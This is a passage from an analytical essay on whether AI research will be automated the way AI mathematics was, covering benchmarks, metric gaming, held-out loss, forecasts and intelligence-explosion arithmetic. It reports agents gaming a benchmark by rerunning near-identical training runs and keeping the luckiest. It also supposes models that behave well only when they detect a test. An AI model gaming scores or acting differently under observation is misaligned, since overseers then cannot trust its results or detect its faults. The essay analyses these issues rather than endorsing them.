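| OpenAI, October | Finish a task of two to four hours that a researcher gave it | OpenAI's estimate | 46% of tasks |
| Anthropic, August | Lead a piece of research work | Claude | About 26% of the work |
| METR, autumn | Help people improve models faster | METR's staff | About twice the earlier pace, perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI |
| InnovationEval | Carry out a whole project alone | Epoch AI's researchers | 15% of SDPO's gain |
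| Ten alignment failures | Reduce failures that people could already measure | Measurements of each failure | Better than ideas from 28 researchers |
| TASTE | Pick the better of two proposals | Experts' preferences | 60% at best, later about 50% or less |

These results are compatible because they cover different amounts of work, done with different amounts of human help. Suppose a project has five steps and an agent has a 79 percent chance of completing each one, the rate for monitoring training runs. If every step must succeed and nobody helps, the agent finishes the project only 31 percent of the time. At 46 percent per step, it finishes 2 percent of the time. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can retry some of them, but an agent that is good at helping with single steps can still do poorly on whole projects when it works alone.

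A person who notices a failed step can repair it or do it by hand, so Anthropic's researchers could double their pace even with agents that would make no progress unsupervised. The doubling therefore gives little indication of how well the agents would work alone.

The measurements also differ in which models they cover. InnovationEval's main result came from two models that their developers had replaced by the time it appeared, while Anthropic's staff use models the public has never seen. A new test can also become too easy within months. Anthropic reports that scores on one benchmark where AI must reproduce research results rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could then measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,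 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR's staff published in November, adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

### How quickly ordinary practice changed

The median researcher at OpenAI went from modest to daily use of agents in about eight months, far faster than computer algebra or proof assistants spread among mathematicians. Adoption was easier there because people at the company built the tools, so researchers elsewhere may take longer. Daily use is also not yet a milestone, which requires machines to take over a whole task. Coding is the most likely candidate, but agents still fail at three quarters of the serving code tasks that researchers give them.

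Automation has gone further in smaller parts of the work. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

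## Where AI research resembles mathematics and where it differs

Agents at AI companies do best at tasks with a quick and reliable check, and AI's first successes in mathematics came on tasks of the same kind. Whether automation of the rest of AI research will follow the same course as in mathematics depends on how similar the two fields are.

### Patel's argument

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing much ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel argues that this is a serious limitation in mathematics, because the subject's purpose is to extend human understanding. The idea of a group matters far more than the exact number of unit distances among *n* points. Mathematicians care about such counting questions mainly because they may lead to new theory.

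AI companies, by contrast, want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better, and care little about theory for its own sake. Patel adds that fifteen years of progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, have required little new theory. Settling random conjectures adds little to mathematics, but trying thousands of changes to a training method and keeping the ones that work would be very valuable. Skill at well-scoped problems should therefore matter more in AI research than in mathematics.

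Patel also thinks AI research and mathematics both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has an unfinished essay on how somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

Before the transformer, most language models read text one word at a time and kept a fixed-size summary of what they had read. A computer could not start on the thousandth word until it had processed the previous 999, so it could not share the work among many processors. Details from early words also tended to fade. *Attention* lets a model draw on any earlier word directly, by calculating how relevant each one is and taking a weighted average. In "the keys that I left in the car are missing", for example, the model can connect "are" to "keys" and give little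 weight to "car". Before 2017, many researchers had recognized that attention could help with both problems. The transformer's inventors kept attention and dropped word-by-word reading.

If Douglas is right, researchers already had the main idea and needed to try the right combination. But hindsight makes this example look stronger than it is, because Douglas knows which combination worked. A researcher in 2015 had many other plausible combinations to try and had to train a model to test each one. Patel's argument therefore depends on how much compute researchers need to test an idea and how reliable the test is.

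### Proofs are right or wrong, but scores can mislead

A proof assistant's kernel rejects a false proof however persuasive it looks, but AI researchers judge a training method by its scores, which can rise for the wrong reasons. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is the podcaster's reply to critics including Cindy Wu, who had objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". If people define a metric badly, a model can raise its score without getting better at what they wanted. Wu argues that preventing this takes carefully built data and training environments, that building them is most of the work of creating general AI, and that Patel had skipped over it. The InnovationEval agents showed the problem on a small scale by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest.

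In AI research, a metric may be a good guide only until developers start training models to score well on it. Mathematics has a similar problem, since a formal statement may not mean what people intended. But experts who have read a statement carefully can trust every proof of it that the proof assistant's kernel accepts.

Patel's main answer is *held-out loss*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers hold some text out of training, record the probability the model gives to each correct next token in it, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gives the correct token probability 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a loss of about 0.69. The model never trains on the held-out text, so it cannot lower the loss by memorizing it.

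In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyze OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assign to the correct token has gone from rising about 2 percent a year to rising about 17 percent a year. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes the figures as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining is still improving.

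Patel's own research shows one limit of this measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using each year's published methods on each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. They could not compare these models by their loss on one fixed text, because the training data varied and a model tends to predict text better when it resembles its training data. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier. At the largest scale they tried, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Held-out loss was therefore unsuitable for measuring the effect of data, the larger of the two sources of progress. OpenAI's chart needs similar caution, because a model trained on more code would probably predict OpenAI's code better without being better at everything else.

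Held-out loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models by pretraining loss alone would have missed one of the most important advances of recent years.

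Even an accurate measurement can leave the cause of a change unclear. OpenAI's loss may have fallen faster because AI is speeding up research, but a commenter, gw (2026), suggests a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it fixed the problems, it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations need to be better than this one.

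Patel suggests further measures that don't depend on how a model was trained:

- how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen
- how quickly it could work out general relativity after reading only texts written before 1700
- how many open mathematical problems it can solve

Developers can train for tests like these too. Patel himself said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 conversation with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, that there is no fundamental difference between a benchmark and a training environment. Every good measure is therefore likely to become a target, so Wu's objection applies here too.

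Real improvements in AI show up on many measures at once. The transformer was designed to beat the best translation systems, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first tested reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other tasks. A trick that exploits one metric is unlikely to raise the scores on twenty unrelated ones. Researchers can therefore catch many false improvements by testing widely, though this takes more resources than checking a proof with a proof assistant's kernel and never gives the same certainty.

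Wu's point about data is harder to answer. Patel replies that public pretraining data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text, which requires no expertise outside machine learning. That is a good answer for pretraining, but Wu was also asking how to train models toward goals that nobody has defined precisely, such as good research judgment. Better filters for web pages don't provide a definition, and experts could not easily provide one either, since they often disagreed when they compared research proposals for TASTE.

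### Do small experiments predict large ones?

One checker accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis after the equivalent of about three and a half hours on a single processor thread. Finding a proof can take far more computation. Patel (2026) says in *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, that the company's agents used 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, which he compares to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. The work took only 88 hours because 10,000 agents shared it.

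More agents cannot shorten a training run in the same way, because its steps must happen in order, each starting from the model the previous step produced. gw cites outside estimates that a company's largest runs take three to four months. A company can therefore try only a few ideas a year at full size, however many agents it has.

Small experiments are much cheaper. Patel and Han's largest runs each used 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, which would take about seven hours on one AI chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take seven million chip-hours. Patel estimates that computing for the whole study cost between tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps $100,000. Agents could run many experiments of this size, and the results would be valuable if they predicted what happens in large runs.

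Small training runs do not always show how well a method will work in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods that help little or even do harm in small runs but help a lot in large ones. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>.

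Suppose a rival to mixture of experts makes training 1.5 times as efficient at every size. A team that tested both methods only at 10<sup>20</sup> operations would choose the rival and lose most of the possible gain. If the benefit of mixture of experts grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size, tests at 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> would show gains of about 1.4-fold and 1.8-fold, and the team could extrapolate from them. Extrapolation works only if the trend continues, and a team may never retest a method that did harm in the first test. Davidson guesses that this problem will only slightly limit how far AI can speed up its own development, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

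Small cases can mislead mathematicians too. Tables of primes, for example, make the standard estimate seem always too high. But mathematicians learned that exceptions exist without having to count far enough to reach one, because a proof can cover numbers of every size. AI researchers usually have no proof that a method will work in a large model, so eventually they have to train one. This need for large training runs is a more serious problem for Patel's analogy than misleading scores, since researchers can reduce the risk of a misleading score by adding more tests. It does not explain all of AI's difficulties, however. The InnovationEval agents had the resources to test their ideas and still made little progress.

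### Understanding and performance

Patel is right that AI companies can profit from results nobody understands. If a company found a training method that halved its costs but was as hard to understand as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it would probably start using the method the same week.

Theory might still improve performance. A commenter on an essay by Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, points out that nobody has a complete mathematical theory of why deep learning works. An AI system far better than people at mathematics might help develop one, and engineers could then design networks from principles instead of by trial and error. Mathematical ability would then speed up AI research in another way besides the one Patel describes. This is speculative, since theory has contributed little to the field's progress so far.

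Understanding matters much more for safety. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A developer who tests it in 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then has a million conversations a day with the model, about 100 will go wrong each day. A larger test would reveal this fault, but testing may never reveal one that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to try, or in a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. To rule out such faults, researchers need to know why the model behaves as it does. Safety research therefore resembles mathematics in purpose. In both fields, a good result that nobody can explain leaves the main question open.

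A company can make its models more capable without getting better at overseeing them. Lorica argues that the share of AI development done by AI and progress in monitoring AI systems deserve at least as much attention as the models' performance.

Progress in mathematics might help with safety directly. Hilton says in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that mathematical AI already helps with theoretical alignment research and could speed it up significantly, though philosophical obstacles may remain. For example, before anyone can prove that a system is safe, someone has to define "safe" precisely. As in formal mathematics, a proof assistant's kernel can't check whether that definition is the right one.

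### Who supplies the problems?

AI research has no collection of open questions comparable to the one mathematicians have built over centuries. OpenAI drew on that collection to give its model about 4,000 questions. Specialists had already judged many of them worth answering, and the answers would not change while the model worked.

In AI research, the nearest equivalents to mathematical conjectures are the known weaknesses of current models. Patel has long argued that these models lack basic learning abilities, and he notes that people master new video games much faster than AI does. Anybody can understand and score the problem of building a model that learns an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person, or one that reaches a given level of performance with half the computing power. But while a proof settles a conjecture permanently, a better training method only sets a new record, and a failed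 attempt gives little indication of whether a better method exists.

Researchers can also turn a past discovery into a test problem, as InnovationEval does by hiding a published paper from the agent. But somebody had to find the original question first. Sanderson quotes a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones come up with conjectures and the greatest come up with definitions. He doubts that a benchmark could measure the last two. He thinks the evidence will instead come from mathematicians beginning to say that a conversation with a model helped them decide what their field should study.

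Patel and Sanderson discuss the example of group theory at length. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations of degree two, three and four, and wanted one for degree five. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the existing methods depended on symmetry. The expression *ab* + *cd*, for instance, takes only three different values however its four letters are rearranged: *ab* + *cd*, *ac* + *bd* and *ad* + *bc*. This lets mathematicians reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. Lagrange could not find an expression that did the same for degree five.

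About fifty years after Lagrange's work, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for equations of degree five. Évariste Galois then developed the idea of symmetry into the beginnings of group theory, but the papers he submitted were rejected, partly because his writing was incoherent. By Sanderson's account, mathematicians took about a century to agree that the idea was good. Its uses in physics and cryptography also came later. A system that rewarded mathematicians for solving problems would not have rewarded Lagrange.

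AI researchers usually find out sooner than mathematicians whether an idea is good. The transformer's inventors could compare its translations with those of existing systems as soon as they had trained it, so AI researchers can confirm a good idea within months. This difference favors Patel's argument. The main exceptions are ideas that help only in large models. These can look like failures for years if nobody pays for a large enough test.

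Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees with Patel about engineering but not about its consequences. Lambert expects AI to be better than any person within a few years at the engineering needed to run models across many chips. This would make experiments far easier and good ideas more valuable than good execution, but it would not dramatically change the nature of the models. Patel thinks current models, with enough persistence, can find many of the ideas too. He is more likely to be right if the next advances resemble the transformer, which combined parts that researchers already knew, than if they resemble group theory.

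### Hilton's view that mathematics may stay far ahead

Hilton's essay, written after AI had won Olympiad gold, describes a world in which AI is vastly better than people at mathematics for several years but still worse than people at most office jobs. By "vastly better" he means that AI could return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. He thought this plausible within four to eight years. World economic growth would meanwhile stay below 10 percent a year.

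Developers can train AI on mathematics cheaply because software can check the results. Hilton thought that taking AI far beyond human ability would also require a way to generate enough varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty, and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. Both seemed achievable, and AI has since become much better at this translation.

Most jobs lack such a check. For example, it may take years to tell whether somebody has managed a small business well, so a model gets little feedback to learn from. AI companies could pay to collect long-term feedback, but Hilton thought that setting this up might take several years. He therefore found it plausible that automation of other work would lag behind that of mathematics by two to five years or more.

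Hilton also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which was then about 0.01 percent of world output. Even if it grew tenfold every four years, a projection he called very bullish, it would reach only about 1 percent by 2033. Revenue has since grown much faster, which weakens this part of his argument. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, nearly 0.1 percent of world output, a level Hilton projected for about 2029. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much work AI does, however.

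Patel describes the present much as Hilton does. When a commenter complained that AI was far less impressive in a real job, Patel replied that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot be his video editor. The disagreement is about whether AI research is more like mathematics or video editing. Hilton deliberately left the effects of automated AI research out of the forecast, and acknowledged in the comments that such research "might be a different story".

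One commenter takes a position between them. The commenter thought that an AI system far better than people at everything easy to check could do much of the programming and some small experiments, and that automating all research engineering might triple the speed of AI progress. But the commenter found it plausible that such a system would fall short at most office jobs, and even more plausible that it could not fully automate AI research. This view best fits the evidence from autumn 2026, when Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before but agents still did poorly on whole projects without help.

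Events in 2027 could favor one view over the other.

| What to watch | Result that would favor Patel | Result that would favor Hilton |
|---|---|---|
| New training methods | Agents invent methods that still help in the largest runs | Agents improve small experiments, but people supply the ideas that work at full size |
| Work that is hard to score | AI improves at it soon after improving at mathematics and code | AI stays far behind people at it for years |
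| Unfamiliar video games | Models learn a new game about as fast as a person | Models need long training on each new kind of game |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may provide further evidence once mathematicians understand it. In June, five months before its release, Sanderson described two forms that a proof might take. It might connect fields that people had already developed, which would suit a model that has read everything but would reveal little about its ability to do other work. Or it might require a large new theory, in which case Sanderson would be surprised if a model able to build one had no effect elsewhere in the economy. Alpöge and Claude borrowed from Stepanov's method and used known operations, which suggests that the proof connects existing ideas. Specialists may yet find that chaining so many of these operations together amounts to a new theory.

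Some impressive results would not help decide whether AI will take over AI research quickly or slowly, because people on both sides expect them. In the debate Patel hosted in November, Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

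## What the comparison implies for forecasts of automated AI research

A *milestone forecast* gives a date for a defined event, such as AI matching the best human researchers. A *task-share model* uses the fraction of the work that machines do to calculate how much faster the whole job gets done. The mathematical cases can only partly test both methods, because proving a theorem rarely improves the prover in the way that better AI research produces better AI researchers.

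### Milestones and their dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts several thresholds, and expects an Automated Coder before a Superhuman AI Researcher. An Automated Coder exists once the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

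In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained a weakness in their original method, which extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete. Nobody knows what length an Automated Coder would need to handle, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, 5 and 9.

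Lifland and colleagues' November update followed METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. If the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level without AI, then AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2), the figure they use. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. In the update, they estimated in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

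| What they extrapolated | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

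The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods depend heavily on what happened at one company over about a year, and outsiders cannot see most of METR's key evidence. All three of the group's updates in 2026 also moved toward earlier dates. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to guess the direction of the next revision. Three revisions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the group reacted too slowly, as most forecasters of AI mathematics did.

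OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions, which the company's research intern does not do. Elsewhere OpenAI describes the same goal as having "a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems working with people. OpenAI could meet this second target without meeting the first, because AI could do much of the research while people still choose every question.

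On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones by asking what would happen to output if all the people, or all the machines, disappeared.

- *Adequacy* is the point at which machines can first make some progress without people. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously, but with nobody to operate them they would produce nothing.
- *Parity* is the point at which losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people.
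- *Supremacy* is the point at which removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached it, since a person on a computer's team can only get in the way.

Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. People may not notice when it reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to machines that could barely do it.

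The Superhuman AI Researcher threshold is close to a demanding version of parity. It requires that a company prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best people alone. People working with the machines might still add a great deal, so a forecast that the threshold will be reached in 2027 does not imply that human researchers will be useless then. Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

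### The arithmetic of task shares

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that change will be gradual and that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. His claim is about jobs in general, but a simple formula shows why research as a whole might also speed up less than its most automated parts.

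Suppose a project used to take 100 days. AI takes over tasks that filled a fraction *p* of that time and does them *s* times as fast. Those tasks now take 100*p*/*s* days, and the rest still take 100(1 − *p*) days. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Toner and colleagues distinguish the tasks of research engineers, such as writing code and watching for crashes, from those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and allocating computing power. If engineering filled 70 of the 100 days and AI does it ten times as fast, engineering now takes 7 days and the whole project takes 37, so *S* is about 2.7. Even if engineering took no time, the scientists' work would still take 30 days, so *S* could not exceed about 3.3.

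The formula can also estimate the share of work AI has taken over from the overall speedup. Dynomight's estimate of a 50 percent gain for mathematical research puts *S* at 1.5, which means AI has saved a third of the old working time. If AI is ten times as fast as a person, it must have taken over tasks that filled 37 percent of that time. If it is only twice as fast, those tasks must have filled 67 percent.

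At Anthropic, Claude led about 26 percent of research work in August. If that share measures working time, and all the gain came from those tasks, the speed-up *S* could be at most 1.35. Cotra infers a tenfold speed-up for Anthropic's researchers, which would require AI to save nine tenths of their time. Unless that estimate is too high or the formula is a poor fit, most of the gain must come from work that people and Claude share.

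| Share of old working time automated | *S* if AI is 10 times as fast | *S* if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

With the faster AI, raising the share of tasks automated from 50 to 70 percent makes research about 1.6 times as fast, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent makes research more than five times as fast. Research can therefore speed up suddenly near the end even if the share rises steadily. People who expect gradual automation and people who expect a milestone may disagree only about the last few tasks.

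The table also shows a risk in extrapolating uplift. Uplifts of 2, 3, 5 and 9 require AI to save at least 50, 67, 80 and 89 percent of the old working time, respectively. The curve is smooth, but the tasks left at 80 percent may differ in kind from those AI has already learned. If they mostly require research judgment, which developers have no reliable way to score, progress could stall there without any warning in the earlier figures.

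### When people reorganize their work

The formula holds only if people keep doing the same mixture of tasks. Consider a researcher who spends 20 hours a week running experiments and 20 deciding which to run. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the researcher could keep spending 20 hours on each and run ten times as many experiments. If experiments and thought are equally important and can partly replace each other, as with labor and computing power in Cotra's calculation, output rises by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. Output then has no ceiling, because more experiments can always make up for a shortage of thought. If the extra experiments mostly repeat what the first ones showed, the true speed-up is closer to 1.8.

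The gain can also look too large when people reorganize their work around AI. A researcher who used to draw one chart a day may now ask AI for fifty and look at three. The number of charts has risen fiftyfold, but the other 47 weren't worth making. Lines of code are a misleading measure for the same reason.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) adds that AI companies can choose what to automate. They can see which tasks take up their researchers' time, record how people do them, and train models to do them. Running experiments, finding bugs and spotting anomalies suit this approach, and none requires an AI that can do research alone. The essay therefore treats tests of independent research as a poor guide to how fast a company is speeding up. Results from autumn 2026 support this, since Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while agents did badly on whole projects.

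### What each method would have made of mathematics

Suppose someone in 1950 had listed four milestones: a program proves a theorem, a computer helps prove a famous theorem, a proof assistant checks a famous theorem, and AI solves a famous open problem. These happened in 1956, 1976, 2005 and 2026. The dates are fairly clear, but the first three milestones made little difference to most mathematicians. Computer algebra, which is not on the list, changed their daily work more than any of those three, and it has no single date.

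A task-share model would have forecast the spread of computer algebra well, because the share of calculation that machines did rose for decades. It would have failed in 2024 on new proofs, because the share that machines found had been close to zero for almost seventy years, and extending that trend would have predicted a few more years near zero.

Machines can be far better than people at several tasks in a field without being able to run it. In terms of Cotra's milestones, computers reached supremacy in long calculations decades ago, since having a person do some of the arithmetic would only slow it down and add mistakes. Kernels have reached it in checking formal proofs step by step. Yet nobody has shown that machines have reached even adequacy in mathematical research as a whole, because people have so far chosen the famous problems and decided which results mattered.

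Mathematics may also be a misleading guide to how abruptly AI research will be automated. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that AI research will be automated more steadily than other intellectual work, because AI companies are always trying to automate it and use each improvement immediately. Other fields, it argues, change abruptly when companies turn to them. Theorem proving fits this account, since it had attracted little investment before models went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 28 months. However, AI research feeds back into itself, unlike theorem proving.

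### Research that improves the researcher

Some advances in mathematics make later ones easier. A theorem in Mathlib saves work for whoever needs it next, and AlphaProof learned from the proofs it found. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not make Claude noticeably better at proving anything else, whereas a better training method can improve the next model at every task, including the search for training methods. Patel argues that even narrow AI could therefore have broad effects. He imagines models that are disproportionately good at AI research making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

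Whether such progress would keep accelerating depends on whether researchers improve faster than problems get harder. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI that can do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods and data. Let *r* be the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Their condition for acceleration is *r* > 1.

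To see why, suppose software becomes twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort doubles.

1. If *r* is 1.5, keeping up the old pace through one doubling of efficiency takes only about 1.6 times the effort. The company has twice the effort, so the next doubling comes sooner, and the one after that sooner still.
2. If *r* is 0.5, keeping up the old pace takes four times the effort. The company has only twice as much, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

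Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above 1. They compared growth in the number of researchers, which is only a rough measure of effort, with how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell. For example, the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given level of accuracy fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months.

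The main objection is that researchers also need computing power for experiments. In the past, companies added people and chips together. Suppose people and chips matter equally, and *r* is 1.5 when both grow together. If only the number of people doubles, total effort rises by a factor of about 1.4, which is half a doubling, so the effective value of *r* falls to 0.75 and the acceleration fades. Eth and Davidson reply that better software has also made experiments cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. That would raise the effective value again, but nobody knows by how much.

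They give a similar answer to the objection that training each new model takes months. More efficient methods can shorten a training run, but a company can also use the compute saved to train a larger model, in which case the run takes as long as before.

Recent evidence has weakened the objection about computing power without removing it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if experiments strictly limited progress, faster labor could not have roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. The limit might still appear later, once labor has grown much more. Davidson takes the METR report as strong evidence that full automation is near but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, which he says "could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if progress does not keep accelerating.

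In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of the doubling came from labor. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, since labor and computing power are each of little use without the other. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. After this correction, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 percent to less than half. At exactly half, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

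That would remove much of the basis for the AI Futures Project's 2027 date. But Tadepalli infers the growth in computing power from Anthropic's incentives. METR saw internal data and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot determine who is right while the data remain redacted.

### Why one median is 2027 and another is 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. He also thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, whereas Erdil's median is 2040.

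In the discussion Patel hosted, Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in a feedback loop that runs on fixed computing power. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement, enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in this. Under Eth and Davidson's condition, Kokotajlo's view requires *r* to stay above 1 for a long time after people stop taking part in the research, while Erdil's holds if *r* starts below 1 or soon falls below it.

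They also seem to disagree about how soon the weaknesses of present models will be fixed. Kokotajlo thinks automated research would quickly fix problems such as AI's need for far more data than a person needs. Without an intelligence explosion, somebody has to fix each problem at a more ordinary pace, which makes a date around 2040 easier to understand.

Some of the gap may come from differing definitions. "Full automation" can mean replacing the researchers at an AI company or automating the whole economy, which is a much larger achievement. Erdil is not skeptical of AI capabilities, and both men think even the lower probability warrants serious preparation.

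The probabilities are close enough that the outcome will not discredit either forecaster. Erdil gives the explosion a 20 percent chance of coming before 2029. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50 percent and the explosion comes by then, the weight a listener gives Kokotajlo relative to Erdil should rise by a factor of 2.5. If it does not come, Erdil's relative weight should rise by a factor of 1.6.

### What to watch

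The mathematical cases suggest that forecasters would learn more from other measurements than from benchmark scores and famous results, though these will attract the most attention. Companies hold most of the data, and Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

**Time to finish a fixed task.** OpenAI's success rates on open problems were hard to compare because the lists of problems kept changing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this by giving everyone the same task, which was to make a training script run faster. Each person was randomly assigned one of two Claude models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot, and a script's running time is easy to score. Repeating the test with each new model,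 and on tasks that require more judgment, would show whether the speed-up extends beyond engineering.

The proof of the four color theorem took over a thousand hours of computer time, but the hours people spent checking and repairing it determined how soon others could rely on it. A company could record its **human hours per accepted result**, meaning the time people spend specifying, correcting and checking each research result that it goes on to use. If agents produce ten times as many results and the hours per result stay the same, people have become the bottleneck.

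People chose the question in all six mathematical cases. Forecasters should find out what share of a company's large experiments an AI proposed, and whether those experiments turned out as well as the ones people proposed. Comparing results is a slower test of AI's research judgment than comparing its preferences with those of experts, but a more convincing one. A rise in the share of experiments proposed by AI would also be the clearest sign that OpenAI is approaching the stronger version of its 2028 goal.

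Proof assistants had enthusiastic users for decades before most mathematicians had any reason to try one. AI companies' staff are similarly unrepresentative of researchers in general. Rapid adoption of AI research tools by university groups and smaller companies that did not build them would show that the gains from these tools do not depend on unreleased models or expert users.

Agent outages and staff holidays already give companies accidental tests of parity between agents and people. If research slows more in a week without agents than in a week without people, the company may be near parity. A week is too short to show whether agents working alone would eventually get stuck, so a longer planned trial would be better evidence.

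**Software progress at fixed computing power.** An estimate of *r* has to come from AI research, because no case from mathematics can supply one. Companies would need to publish how much more efficient their methods become, how much labor and experimental computing power they used, and how the gains change with the size of the training run. Davidson has asked for such data, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for releasing it. The most informative data would come from a period when a company's computing power for research stayed flat while its agents improved. If each doubling of efficiency then took less time than the last, the case for an intelligence explosion would become much stronger.
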